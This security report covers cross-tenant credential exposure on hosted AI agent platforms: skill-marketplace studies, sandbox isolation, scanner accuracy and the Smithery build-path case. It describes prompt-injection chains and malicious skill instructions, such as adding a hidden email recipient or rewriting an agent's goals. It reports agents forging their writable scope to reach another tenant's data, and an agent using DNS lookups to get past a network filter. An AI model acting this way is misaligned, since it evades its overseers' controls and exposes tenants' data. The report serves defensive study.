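# Cross-tenant failures in shared AI agent runtimes: how one flawed skill can expose other customers' credentials

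## Shared agent runtimes, and how a flaw in one skill can reach other customers

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on what the model writes, by running code, editing files, querying a database or sending a message. Some people run agents on their own computers, but many companies use a hosted platform, where one provider runs many customers' agents on the same servers. The servers and services that run these agents form a shared agent runtime. Each customer is a tenant, whose data and credentials should stay separate from every other tenant's.

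Agents do much of their useful work in outside systems such as calendars, code repositories and customer databases. Each of these requires a credential, a secret that proves identity to a service. A credential may be an API key (a long string that identifies a program or account), an OAuth token (a usually short-lived pass that lets one program use an account held with another) or a cloud access token. Tenants also extend their agents with skills, which are add-ons made of written instructions and often code. Third parties often write them, and the term also covers similar extensions such as plugins. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard introduced in late 2024.

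A hosted platform keeps code and text from strangers on the same machines as many companies' account credentials. A cross-tenant failure occurs when someone gains access to the code, text or credentials of a tenant they aren't authorized to access. Whether a flawed skill can cause one depends more on the provider's safeguards around the skill than on the skill itself.

### How a hosted agent handles a request

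When an employee asks a hosted agent to read a customer's email and open a ticket for the engineers, the model receives the provider's standing instructions, the employee's request and a list of the installed skills as text, followed by the email. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent adds skills to this text in stages. At startup, it loads only each skill's name and description. If a description fits the request, the model reads that skill's full instruction file. The agent loads further files and runs scripts when the instructions call for them, but the model receives only a script's output, never its source code.

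The model receives all of this as natural language, and nothing in the format separates instructions from data. This makes prompt injection possible, where the agent follows text from an untrusted source, such as a sentence in the customer's email, as if it were an instruction from its user.

The model then writes out an action. The harness, a program around the model, passes the action either to an MCP server or to a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and networks that code inside it can reach. The agent now needs an identity, which it gets from the control plane, the part of the platform that creates agents, decides whose identity they run under and hands out their credentials.

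Platforms differ in how they supply credentials. On Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, according to AWS's *Security and access controls*, the agent takes on a role, a cloud identity with a list of permissions, that the customer owns. The virtual machine hosting the session has an internal address that returns temporary credentials for the role, and AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code inside the machine can call this address. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a credential proxy, a service outside the sandbox that adds the real credential to a request so that code inside never holds it. Anthropic keeps OAuth tokens in a vault, and the proxy receives a token tied to the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and makes the call itself.

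The ticket system opens the account when it receives a valid credential, and nothing in the request shows whether the employee, the sender of the email or the author of a skill caused it.

### What tenants share

Providers save money and time by reusing machines and services, but everything they reuse is a point of contact between tenants. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on lightweight confinement of agent code, gives the example of a Python call that lasts 50 milliseconds, for which the work of setting up a container or virtual machine is disproportionate.

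The lowest layer is the host kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory, files and devices for every program on a machine. A kernel bug that one tenant's code can trigger may therefore expose every tenant on that machine. A worker process is a long-running program that takes jobs from many tenants. Their data pass through the same memory, and only the program's own bookkeeping keeps them apart. Plugins that load directly into such a process are a particular worry. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested three agent platforms with five models. Malicious plugins, which run inside the agent's own process with its full privileges, succeeded every time on the platforms without extra hardening, with every model. Those were single-user agents, so the plugins crossed no tenant boundary, but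 in a worker shared by 40 tenants, the same privileges would extend to all 40 tenants' data.

Tenants also share systems outside the machine where the agent runs. A build machine turns a tenant's uploaded code into a running server and may hold a credential for the provider's own systems. In 2025, one build setting at Smithery, a host of MCP servers, put more than 3,000 hosted servers within an attacker's reach. A package service supplies software libraries to sandboxes, so all of them can connect to it, even if they have no other route to the internet. A memory store keeps conversations, cached results and documents for later use. *Securing the Agent* (2026), a paper on agents for companies, points out that a search that ranks documents only by similarity to the query can return one that belongs to another tenant.

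The last shared component is the service identity, the account under which the provider's software calls other services. It is easy to overlook because it is only an entry in an access list. If one identity acts for every tenant, the service it calls cannot tell tenants apart. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* describes an example. A company builds a product on AgentCore, which makes it a provider with its own tenants, and its backend calls AWS under a single identity for all its users. AWS checks that this identity may use the agent and that the session ID has the right format, but not that the session belongs to the user making the request. If the backend accepts session IDs from its users, a properly logged-in user can supply another user's session ID and send a request into that person's session. AWS tells customers to tie sessions to users in their own backend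 or, for high-security deployments, to give each user or group of tenants a separate identity.

### What each kind of sandbox separates

A process sandbox runs an ordinary program under rules that limit which files it can open and which network connections it can make. The host kernel enforces these rules. Apple's Seatbelt works this way, and so do several Linux tools. Such sandboxes start fast (the target for *Sandlock* is under ten milliseconds), but every program still sends its requests, known as system calls, to the same kernel. gVisor's developers, who offer a rival approach, describe a program in this position as one system call away from taking over the host. They add that the rules work only if someone fits them closely to each program, which is hard on a platform that runs whatever its tenants upload.

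Containers give each program its own view of the files, the running processes and the network, but they share the host kernel. Ghosh (2026) concludes in *Tracekit Box*, a paper on an open-source sandbox for agents, that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in every container on the machine. AWS offers an AgentCore option that lets several agents run on one rented server, in containers or as plain processes. Its guidance states that neither is a security boundary between agents and that all agents on the server must trust one another.

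gVisor itself is a user-space kernel. It is a program that stands between the tenant's code and the host, intercepts the system calls and answers them with its own reimplementation of Linux. It sometimes makes a limited call to the host kernel to do so but never passes one straight through. To break out, its developers say, an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor's kernel and the host's, which share no code. The price is speed, and some software that depends on subtle kernel behaviour runs badly or not at all.

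A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, isolated from the host by the processor's hardware. The best-known program for running microVMs is Firecracker, which is open source and emulates only a few devices, leaving an attacker little to probe. Ghosh puts its boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. AWS gives each session on AgentCore's standard service its own microVM and destroys the microVM afterwards. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on microVMs for coding agents, lists E2B and Vercel Sandbox among the commercial agent platforms that use them. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft's hosted agents also get a virtual machine per session.

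The boundary around a microVM is strong but not absolute. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a Firecracker bug that might have let someone with full control of a microVM run code on the host. The attack required an optional setting and other preconditions. AWS said that none of its services were affected, and a fix was available when the notice came out. AWS also runs each Firecracker process inside a companion program, the jailer, as a second line of defence. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a flaw in the jailer. Ordinary virtual machines expose more to attack. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model with strong hacking skills broke out of an ordinary virtual machine three times.

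In the 2025 and 2026 cases, the placement of the isolation boundary matters at least as much as its strength. A microVM around a worker that serves 40 tenants protects the host from the worker but doesn't protect the tenants from each other. gVisor's developers say that anyone who exploits a program inside one of its sandboxes gets everything that sandbox can reach, so different customers' work belongs in different sandboxes. *AST06 — Weak Isolation*, a guidance page from the software-security non-profit OWASP, applies the same reasoning within a single agent. Skills often run with all their agent's rights because sandboxing is missing, optional or off by default, so the page recommends a separate compartment for each skill.

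These sandboxes also don't control the services that the code inside is allowed to call. gVisor's *Security Model* notes that an attacker doesn't need to break out of a container if the host runs an exploitable service that the container can reach over the network, and concludes that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture."

### The chain from one skill to another tenant's account

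A complete attack of this sort has six steps.

1. Entry: the attacker gets text or code into a session on the platform, by way of an email, a web page, a skill or simply an account of the attacker's own.
2. Execution: the agent follows the text, or the platform runs the code.
3. Crossing the tenant boundary: the attacker reaches something that belongs to another tenant or that serves several. This may be a sandbox escape, in which code gains access to something outside the sandbox that the sandbox should withhold. It may equally be a request to a shared service.
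4. Reaching a credential: the attacker finds one in memory, in a file, in a log or at an internal address, or finds a component that will use one on request.
5. Getting it out: the attacker moves the credential to a place where he or she can read it. The general term is exfiltration, and it applies to data as well.
6. Use downstream: the credential opens an account at some outside service.

A skill can be vulnerable or malicious. In a vulnerable skill, an honest author has made a mistake, such as letting text from a web page end up in a system command. An attacker still has to find the mistake and get suitable input to it. In a malicious skill, the author is the attacker, and the harmful code or instructions arrive with the installation. Li and colleagues describe a mix of the two, in which an attacker takes over an honest author's account and ships an update. Because users approve a skill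 by name rather than by version, the update inherits both their approval and the skill's existing users.

Neither kind is rare. One scan cited by Li and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills. Once a skill runs, the host determines what it can reach, whatever its author intended. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, a coding agent. Claude Code now offers optional isolation. A skill's author can list the tools that the skill should use, but the standard does not require platforms to enforce the list. Claude Code uses the list when it authorises tools, but Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it.

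### Theft and borrowed authority

Steps four to six also come in two forms. In credential theft, the attacker copies a credential and can use it elsewhere until it expires or someone revokes it. In borrowed authority, the attacker gets an agent or service to use a credential that the attacker never sees. Security engineers call the general problem the confused deputy, in which a program with broad rights acts on behalf of someone who lacks them.

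*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) measured how an agent makes this worse. Many services let the caller name a tenant in each request, check that the caller's credential covers that tenant, and return the data. This check is sound when the caller is an ordinary program whose code determines what it requests. When the caller is a language model, anyone who can put text in front of it can influence which tenant it names. If the credential covers several tenants, as it does for a manager who runs a group of hotels, the request passes the check and the service returns the wrong tenant's data, even though every component worked as specified. In 41 trials, the researchers gave agents a plausible pretext for reading data from a tenant outside the task. The agents made the request in 26 trials, and the service granted all 26 requests.

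They propose removing the tenant's name from the request and deriving it from a signed credential that the agent cannot alter. Without that parameter, none of the available tools could express the forbidden request. In 12 of 56 trials, the agents got around this by forging the scope, which the test setup had left writable. The design therefore works only if the agent cannot write to whatever determines its scope.

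An agent still has borrowed authority when a credential proxy hides the secrets from it. Tracekit Box puts placeholders in the microVM, and a proxy on the host swaps in each real secret only for the services it belongs to. Ghosh acknowledges that the system controls which services an agent may talk to but does not judge what the agent sends them. An injected agent can still delete records in an account it is allowed to use.

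### Which steps an attacker can skip

Few attacks need all six steps. An attacker who publishes a malicious skill doesn't need prompt injection, because the victim installs the code. An attacker who signs up as a customer gains entry by registering, and the service usually lets customers run code.

Attackers usually don't need to escape the sandbox, because the credentials are already inside it. Anthropic had this problem with its first design, which kept the model's harness, the session log and the sandbox in one container. Code that the model wrote ran next to the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment. According to Anthropic, an attacker with those tokens could then start new sessions without the original restrictions. The company considered limiting what the tokens could do, but decided that this relied on a guess about what a model could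 not do with a limited token, so it moved the tokens out of reach instead. AWS has kept credentials available inside the microVM and tells customers to limit the role's permissions. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* makes AWS responsible for the isolation between microVMs, and the customer responsible for the agent's code, its permissions and protection against prompt injection.

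An attack that never escapes the sandbox can still cross the tenant boundary, depending on which credential the sandbox holds. If the credential belongs to the sandbox's own tenant, only that tenant is exposed. If it belongs to the provider and covers every tenant, the attacker can copy it without leaving the sandbox. The crossing, step three of the chain, then happens last, when the attacker uses the credential at the outside service to open other tenants' data.

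An attacker using borrowed authority doesn't need to extract the secret, only the results, which the agent's own reply may carry. If the attacker does need to get a credential out, a list of permitted destinations offers only partial protection. A permitted service can pass data on, and Ghosh notes that this is true of the servers from which programs fetch code modules. Domain-name lookups can also carry data. Ghosh cites OpenAI's September 2026 report that an agent in a training sandbox had used them to reach an outside chatbot, because the network filter did not cover such lookups.

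Browser Use, which runs agents that operate web browsers, has designed its platform to minimize these shortcuts. It says that each agent has a microVM containing no credentials, and that every outbound call passes through a control plane that holds them all. An attacker inside one sandbox would therefore find little to steal. The control plane becomes the main target, and a flaw in it could affect every tenant at once.

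### Counting the exposed credentials

The reach of a flaw can be put as a number. Let R be the set of tenants that an attacker can reach from the flawed skill, and for each tenant t in R let n(t) be the number of that tenant's credentials that are both readable to the attacker and still valid. The number of exposed credentials is then

N = Σ n(t), summed over every tenant t in R.

Baig and colleagues apply a similar idea to data, where a single successful injection can reach the records of every tenant the agent's credential covers, whichever tenant the user was working for.

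Both conditions on n(t) matter in practice. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* reports long-lived API keys stored in plain text in the configuration files of several MCP tools, including official servers for GitLab and Google Maps. It also reports that every account on the same computer could read conversation logs, which may contain keys that users have typed in. The research looked mainly at desktop software, but it notes that other users can read such files on a shared server. It recommends short-lived OAuth tokens with narrow permissions, which leave fewer credentials valid by the time a thief tries to use them.

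The numbers in this example are invented. A platform has 1,000 tenants, each with 6 stored credentials. While a tenant's agent runs, 3 of the 6 are in files and environment variables, where code running alongside the agent can read them, and 1 of those 3 has expired. The other 3 stay in a vault and are valid. One tenant has installed a skill with a flaw that lets an attacker run code. Only the platform changes from one row of the table to the next.

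| Platform | Tenants within reach | Readable and valid | Exposed credentials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each tenant has its own sandbox, and it holds | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 tenants share a worker; 25 have agents running, 15 are idle | 40 | 2 for each running agent; 1 for each idle tenant, from a key left in a log | 25 × 2 + 15 × 1 = 65 |
| The flaw yields an administrative token that can read the vault and every sandbox | 1,000 | 5 | 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 |

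Someone who examined only the skill would rate it equally severe in all three cases. The 2,500-fold difference between the first and last rows comes entirely from the provider's design, mostly from the number of tenants the flaw can reach.

Small changes in the assumptions affect the rows very differently. If all of a tenant's credentials are behind a proxy, the 2 in the first row becomes 0, although the attacker can still use, through the proxy, whichever of the 5 valid credentials it will add for that tenant's agent. If 1 of the 2 valid credentials beside each running agent is a token that lasts an hour, and the attacker copies everything once and waits more than an hour to use it, the shared worker exposes 40 credentials instead of 65. The last row stays at 5,000 because the administrative token lets its holder get fresh tokens from the vault until the provider revokes it.

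N weights every credential equally, so a key to a test calendar adds as much to the count as a key to a company's production database. The provider can use N to estimate how many secrets its tenants will have to replace and how many tenants it has to warn. The harm an attacker could do depends on the permissions each credential carries.

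## Skill marketplaces: how often published skills leak or steal credentials

The count of exposed credentials is based on a tenant that has already installed a flawed skill, so it doesn't measure how often that happens. Many skills come from marketplaces, which are public sites that list third-party skills, usually with little review. Estimates of the share of these skills that are dangerous range from 0.16% to the 26.1% found in the scan cited earlier.

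The figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different things. The 26.1% includes any skill that contains a risky-looking pattern. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this scan could not distinguish an attack from a mistake or show that the suspicious code ever runs. Two other studies ran the skills to find out. Their figures cover only entry, the first of the six steps in a cross-tenant attack.

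### Leaked credentials on SkillsMP

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a random sample of 17,022 skills from SkillsMP, a marketplace that indexes skills from public code repositories. SkillsMP held 170,226 skills, including historical ones, on 12 February 2026. The researchers counted a credential as leaked if it reached any recipient or channel that the skill neither declared nor needed.

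A keyword search for signs of credentials left 8,679 skills, and a closer analysis of their text and code cut these to 3,156. The researchers ran each one in a container with a Claude Code agent and fake credentials, which carried a marker unique to that skill so that any leak could be traced to its source. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with a prompt injection hidden in the material it had to read. Three of the researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that did something suspicious. They judged 907 harmless, typically because the skills sent a credential only where their documentation said they would, and classed 437 as careless and 83 as malicious.

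That makes 520 affected skills, or 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues between them. Sampling error is small, about 0.3 percentage points either way. Missed leaks are a bigger concern, because the code analysis followed a credential only within a single function, and only in Python and JavaScript. On the other hand, 237 of the 437 careless skills leaked reliably only when the researchers attacked them with an injection, and the researchers counted a leak if even one of three attempts succeeded. The 89.6% of affected skills that the paper describes as leaking during normal execution therefore can't all leak without an attacker.

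Most of the leaks happen because developers print values such as tokens while debugging, then forget to remove the line before publishing. This does little harm on the developer's own computer, where the token appears on a screen, but in an agent the script's output goes to the model and becomes part of the conversation. Anyone who can question the agent or inject a prompt can then try to extract the token. One skill for Google Workspace printed both the user's access token and the refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. The researchers confirmed in the sandbox that an injection could expose them.

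Of the 520 affected skills, 394 exposed credentials through printed output. Printed and other diagnostic output accounts for 1,007 issues, which is 73.5% of the 1,371 caused by carelessness and 59% of all 1,708. On a hosted platform, a printed token may also end up in conversation logs or a memory store.

Another 107 skills had credentials written directly into their files. These are often the author's own, because people publish personal scripts without removing the credentials. One web-scraping skill sent a login cookie stored in its code with every request, no matter who was using it. The immediate victim in such a case is the account's owner, not the tenant who installed the skill. About 72% of these cases showed signs of AI-assisted programming in their development history, but this is little evidence that AI assistance is linked to leaks unless skills without embedded credentials show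 such signs less often.

In 397 of the 520 cases (76.3%), the researchers needed both the skill's text and its code to identify the leak. Code that reads a key and sends it to a server may be doing what the skill is for, which only the text explains. One malicious skill was described as a weather forecast tool, but its code read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker. The text can also cause the leak by telling the agent to pass a user's password to a function that forwards it to an undeclared destination. Code was still more useful for finding suspect skills, since code analysis alone picked out 2,847 of the 3,156 that the team ran. The text mattered more for deciding which of them leaked credentials.

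Developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with hardcoded credentials after Chen and colleagues reported them, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies of the repositories made by other people. Deleting a credential from the original doesn't remove it from a fork, so anyone who can read the fork can use the credential until someone revokes it. Malicious code also spreads through copying. One harmful component appeared in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names.

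### Deliberate attacks

Liu and colleagues looked only for malicious skills. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from SkillsMP and another registry, skills.rest. They used pattern matching and a language model that read the instructions to flag 4,287 skills as suspicious, then ran each of these for up to 60 seconds in a container holding fake credentials. They saw warning signs in 762, such as the fake credentials being sent to an outside server. Two researchers reviewed these 762 by hand and confirmed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected. The registries have since removed all 157.

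This is a lower bound, and possibly a very low one. Liu and colleagues checked 413 of the suspects they had not confirmed and reported that 93.2% contained triggers that the 60-second test had not set off, such as code that waits for a particular date or a production server. If the same share of all unconfirmed suspects had such triggers, and every one that did was malicious, the rate would be about 4%. That is probably too high, because when manual review did not confirm that a skill with warning signs was malicious, the researchers usually judged it harmless. These harmless skills included password managers and security-testing tools.

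The two studies can be compared directly on SkillsMP, where Liu and colleagues confirmed 136 malicious skills out of 73,193 (0.19%) and Chen and colleagues confirmed 83 out of 17,022 (0.49%). Chen and colleagues included historical skills, allowed each run twice as long, and worked from a snapshot more than twice as large, any of which could have raised their rate. A difference in outlook is unlikely to explain the gap, because the teams share several members.

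*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) classifies 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. The skills were found by starting from public warnings and searching for related skills, including others by the same accounts, so the collection shows how attackers work but not how common malicious skills are. The available figures on prevalence come from firms that sell security products. *MalSkillBench* cites a count by Snyk of 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 ClawHub skills, about 1.9%. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites Cisco's March 2026 estimate that a single campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the marketplace.

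Of the 703 skills, 607 used a fake prerequisite. Their instructions tell the agent or the user to first download and run a helper program, which is the malware, so the skill's own files can look harmless. Of the same 703, 247 targeted cryptocurrency. Two accounts published 569 of them. Liu and colleagues found a similar concentration, with one publisher behind 85 of their 157. That publisher reused a template for different well-known brands, and every copy assured users that their credentials were never transmitted. Because so few publishers are responsible, a marketplace's rate of malicious skills can drop sharply when it bans an account and jump when a new campaign starts.

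Much of the harmful code is older than skills. Guo and colleagues found a calculator skill that opened a remote-control connection to an attacker, using code almost identical to that of a malicious Python package, with only the attacker's address changed. The important differences are when the code runs and how it looks to the user. A malicious package usually acts when someone installs it or a program loads it, when there is no obvious reason to read a password file. A skill acts while the agent is carrying out a task for the user, so it can present reading a credential as logging in, collecting files as synchronising context, and running a downloaded program as starting a helper. Legitimate skills need these steps too, so a user who watches the agent work has little reason to stop it.

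A skill can also do harm through its instructions alone. Of the 632 harmful elements that Liu and colleagues labelled, 84.2% were in the skills' instruction files and 8.5% were in executable code. One email skill told the agent to add an attacker's address as a hidden recipient without asking or telling the user. A credential proxy would not prevent this use of borrowed authority.

Guo and colleagues found 12 skills that attacked the agent itself, for example by rewriting its goals. In another case, a skill added a command to the agent's startup settings that would run the attacker's code at the start of every later session, even if the user never used the skill again. On a platform that destroys each sandbox after use, this attack works only if the settings persist.

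### What scanners catch and what they miss

Scanning skills before anyone installs them is one of several defences available to marketplaces and platforms. Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ClawHub skills that they presumed clean. Most of the malicious skills (3,214) were synthetic. The researchers had a language model write many kinds of attack and kept those whose harmful behaviour they could confirm in a sandbox.

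The table gives results for five configurations. The last two columns apply each configuration's error rates to a hypothetical batch of 10,000 skills, 49 of them malicious, which is the rate Chen and colleagues found on SkillsMP.

| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Clean skills flagged | Caught, of 49 | False alarms, of 9,951 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 1.6% | 23.4% | 48 | 2,331 |
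| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 7.3% | 36.6% | 45 | 3,645 |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 13.4% | 15.5% | 42 | 1,542 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 71.3% | 2.1% | 14 | 204 |
| VirusTotal | 78.4% | 0.1% | 11 | 10 |

In this hypothetical batch, someone using Sentry's scanner would have to read 2,379 flagged skills to find 48 attacks, or about one in 50. About half of the alarms from VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines, would be real, but it would miss 38 of the 49 attacks. Liu and colleagues found a similarly low rate of real alarms in their own collection, where they estimated that at most 1.1% of the alarms from Cisco's rule-based scanner were real attacks.

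Guo and colleagues trace both false alarms and missed attacks to the same difficulty. Installing a helper, running a command or asking for a token is malicious only if the advertised task doesn't call for it. Scanners built on language models take the task into account, which helps them find attacks, but they also flag many legitimate skills that need to do these things. Scanners that match known signs of malware rarely flag legitimate skills, but they miss attacks written as plausible instructions. AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model, also had more trouble with prompt injection, finding 74.8% of those attacks compared with 99.2% of the attacks carried by code.

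Combining tools that each check half of a skill didn't solve this. The researchers paired scanners made for software packages with detectors made for prompt injection. One pair found every malicious skill when an alarm from either tool was enough, but it also flagged every clean one. When both tools had to agree, some pairs raised no false alarms but found at most 5% of the malicious skills.

A scanner's detection rate also depends heavily on which skills it is tested on. VirusTotal found 21.6% of the malicious skills in the full benchmark but 87.9% of the 703 real ones from ClawHub, because most of those deliver the sort of malware that antivirus engines recognise. It found only 3 of the 33 real skills that Guo and colleagues classed as credential theft, while Sentry's scanner found 27 and AI-Infra-Guard found 20.

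Results for Cisco's rule-based scanner vary even more. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), it caught 73 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 33 of 60 clean ones. Guo and colleagues measured a detection rate of 35.6%. Ou and colleagues, who tested it on the 157 skills from Liu and colleagues' study, measured 7.2%. The studies used different samples and different rules for what counts as an alarm. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, adding a small language model lowered detection to 85% and raised false alarms to 40 of the 60 clean skills.

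Ou and colleagues propose their own scanner, also called SKILLLITE. On the same 157 skills and 299 clean ones, it missed 26.3% of the attacks and flagged 4.8% of the clean skills, while AI-Infra-Guard missed 12.7% and flagged 16.7%. Most of the rival scanners that use a language model ran on the same small model as SKILLLITE, so they might do better with the larger models many of their users would choose.

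Scanners also disagree on live marketplaces. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that on Skills.sh, two scanners flagged 1,629 skills and three scanners flagged 540. The paper argues for judging a skill together with the repository it comes from. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) examined 206 skills that ClawHub had ruled malicious. Nvidia's scanner, SkillSpector, found no issue in 192 of them. No scanner had flagged 24.3% of the 206, and ClawHub had relied on other evidence for those, such as where the skill came from and its moderation record.

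This disagreement carries over into the research data. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) merged 182,699 records from existing sources and had to label 29,840 of them uncertain, more than three times the 8,779 it labelled malicious.

### The odds for a tenant with 50 skills

Suppose that a tenant picks skills from SkillsMP at random. Each pick has a chance of 520/17,022, or about 3.05%, of being one that leaks or steals credentials. The chance that at least one of 50 is affected is

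1 − (1 − 520/17,022)^50 ≈ 0.79.

The chance passes one half at 23 skills. Counting only the 83 malicious skills, it is about 22% for 50.

The provider of a shared runtime faces the combined risk from all its tenants' skills. If 40 tenants share a worker and each picks five skills at random, the worker runs 200 skills. There is about a 62% chance that at least one is malicious and an over 99% chance that at least one is affected in some way.

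Tenants don't choose skills at random, though; they install popular ones or those that a colleague or their company has approved. Popularity may bring more scrutiny, but Guo and colleagues note that attackers most often impersonate the most popular skills. A count of published skills is therefore not enough to tell whether the rate among installed skills is higher or lower than 3.1%.

Flaws are not independent either. Authors reuse their own code and fork other people's, and a single publisher can upload dozens of versions of one attack. In an extreme case, a tenant might get ten skills from each of five authors, with each author's skills either all affected or all clean. The chance of at least one affected skill would then fall from 79% to 14%, because there are only five independent draws instead of 50. The average number of affected skills would stay at about 1.5, because a tenant with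 any affected skills would have at least ten.

The rates may also be out of date, because the marketplaces have grown since the researchers took their samples. Liu and colleagues later found 12.6 times as many skills as in their January collection.

Finally, an affected skill may expose only the tenant who installed it, unless the platform shares something between tenants, such as a log. Both teams ran their skills in separate containers with no other tenants, so neither 3.1% nor 79% is an estimate of how often a skill causes a cross-tenant failure.

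## Smithery, 2025: one build setting and more than 3,000 hosted servers

Marketplace scanners look for skills that would harm whoever installs them, but a submission can also harm the platform that publishes it and, through the platform, every other customer. Researchers at GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, demonstrated this in June 2025 on Smithery, a registry that also hosted MCP servers for their authors. They changed one folder path in a test server's settings and obtained a token that controlled a cloud account with 3,243 apps, most of them hosted MCP servers.

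### How Smithery built and hosted servers

An author submitted a server by putting its code and a settings file in a GitHub repository. Smithery copied the repository to a build machine and packed the code into a container image, a file that contains a program and everything it needs to run. It then ran the image on machines rented from Fly.io, a cloud company, and users connected their agents to the server over the internet.

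In its early documentation, Smithery told server authors that people could call a hosted server without installing anything or worrying about security. Hosting does remove one risk. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of public MCP servers, explains that a server on a user's own computer runs under that user's identity and can access the same files. A hosted server can't read those files, but its users and every author on the platform depend on how the host handles credentials. Both groups count as tenants here, since authors entrust Smithery with their servers and users entrust it with the keys those servers need.

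*Registry-level MCP security* (2025), a developer's blog post from that April, reports that Smithery had also begun to scan every server's tool descriptions, the text an agent reads to learn what each tool does. Such a scan can catch descriptions meant to manipulate an agent, but it can't catch a harmful build setting, which doesn't appear in them.

### From a folder path to a token

Smithery built images with Docker, a common program for making and running containers. Docker needs build instructions and a folder of files that the instructions can copy into the image. The author wrote the instructions and named the folder. The folder setting is useful to people who keep several projects in one repository, a case Smithery's documentation covered.

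Smithery's reference page defined the path as relative to the settings file. The build process accepted any value, including a relative path that led up out of the repository and into the folder containing it. Programmers call this flaw path traversal, and it is much older than AI agents.

The researchers couldn't read the whole disk this way. The build account needed permission to read every file in the chosen folder, and the build instructions had to be inside that folder at a location known in advance. This ruled out the top of the file system, but the folder directly above the repository worked. That folder was the build account's home directory.

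Build instructions can run commands, and the build machine could connect to the internet. The researchers first ran a build that sent them a list of the files in the home directory, including the settings file where Docker keeps its logins. A second build sent them the contents of that file, which included a token for Fly.io's registry, where container images are stored.

The researchers' code didn't have to break out of a container, because Docker copied the home directory into it. Smithery confined authors' code at a later stage, when, according to the company, the function that prepared a server's start command ran inside that server's own sandbox. But the folder path took effect earlier, on a machine that held Smithery's credentials.

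The build stage is risky for tenants to share because every submission passes through it, it runs strangers' code before their servers have their own sandboxes, and it needs a credential to deliver the finished image. GitGuardian does not say whether Smithery used a fresh build machine for each submission. A fresh machine would keep one author's leftover files from the next author, but it wouldn't protect the credential if Smithery put the same credential on every machine. Runlayer, another host, has developers build container images on their own computers, so a developer who points a build at the wrong folder exposes only their own files.

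### From the token to every hosted server

Fly.io accepts the same type of token at its image registry and its machines API, which customers use to list their machines and run commands on them. A token's access depends on the privileges of the identity behind it. The token on the build machine was there to access the registry, but it also worked on the machines API. The researchers used it to list the 3,243 apps, which included parts of Smithery's own service as well as the hosted servers.

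They then ran a harmless command on one hosted server, where it ran as root, the user with full rights over a machine. Fly.io advertises its machines as hardware-virtualized, so the isolation between servers may have been about as strong as a microVM's. The attack didn't test that isolation, because the machines API lets anyone with a sufficiently privileged token for a Fly.io account run commands inside that account's machines.

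Five separate faults made the whole attack possible.

| Fault | Who could have corrected it | What it gave an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The build path could lead outside the submission | Smithery | The build account's home directory |
| A secret lay where a build could read it | Smithery | A login for the image registry |
| One type of token served both the registry and the machines | Fly.io | A registry login that could also control machines |
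| The token had more privileges than the registry required | Smithery | Commands as root on any hosted server |
| Users sent long-lived API keys to the servers | Server authors and the outside services | Keys that still work after Smithery replaces its token |

Fixing the path alone would have stopped this attack. The other faults matter because another mistake in the build process could have exposed the same token. The third and fourth faults are easy to confuse. Fly.io's design allowed a registry login to control machines, and GitGuardian criticises that design for leaving room for error. But Smithery's token could do this only because its identity had those privileges.

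A token limited to the registry would have kept the researchers off the running machines, but it might still have been dangerous. A build machine has to upload images, and if its token works for any app, an attacker may be able to replace another author's server with an altered copy. GitGuardian does not report trying this. The safest token would have covered only the server being built, which in this case was the researchers' own.

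### One captured key and an estimate for the rest

To show what an attacker could gain from controlling a hosted server, the researchers installed a network-monitoring tool on one and recorded the incoming requests. One request contained a client's API key for Brave, a search engine. GitGuardian does not say whose key it was or who had published the server, so it is unclear whether the researchers read a stranger's credential. Its report does establish that they could see other tenants' servers in the account and had a token with permission to run commands on them.

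The key was in the request because Smithery clients put their settings, including any API keys, into the web address they used to connect, as Smithery's *Session Configuration* explained. The settings were encoded in base64, which anyone can reverse. IBM's *Query Parameter Authentication* calls this way of sending keys inherently insecure because the keys may end up in proxy logs, browser history and server logs.

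Smithery advised users to save sensitive keys in a profile with the company instead, which kept the keys out of the address users connected to. But Smithery also required hosted servers to receive settings as part of an address, so an attacker listening on the server would probably have seen the key either way. Encrypting the connection wouldn't have solved this, because a server needs the readable key to call the outside service.

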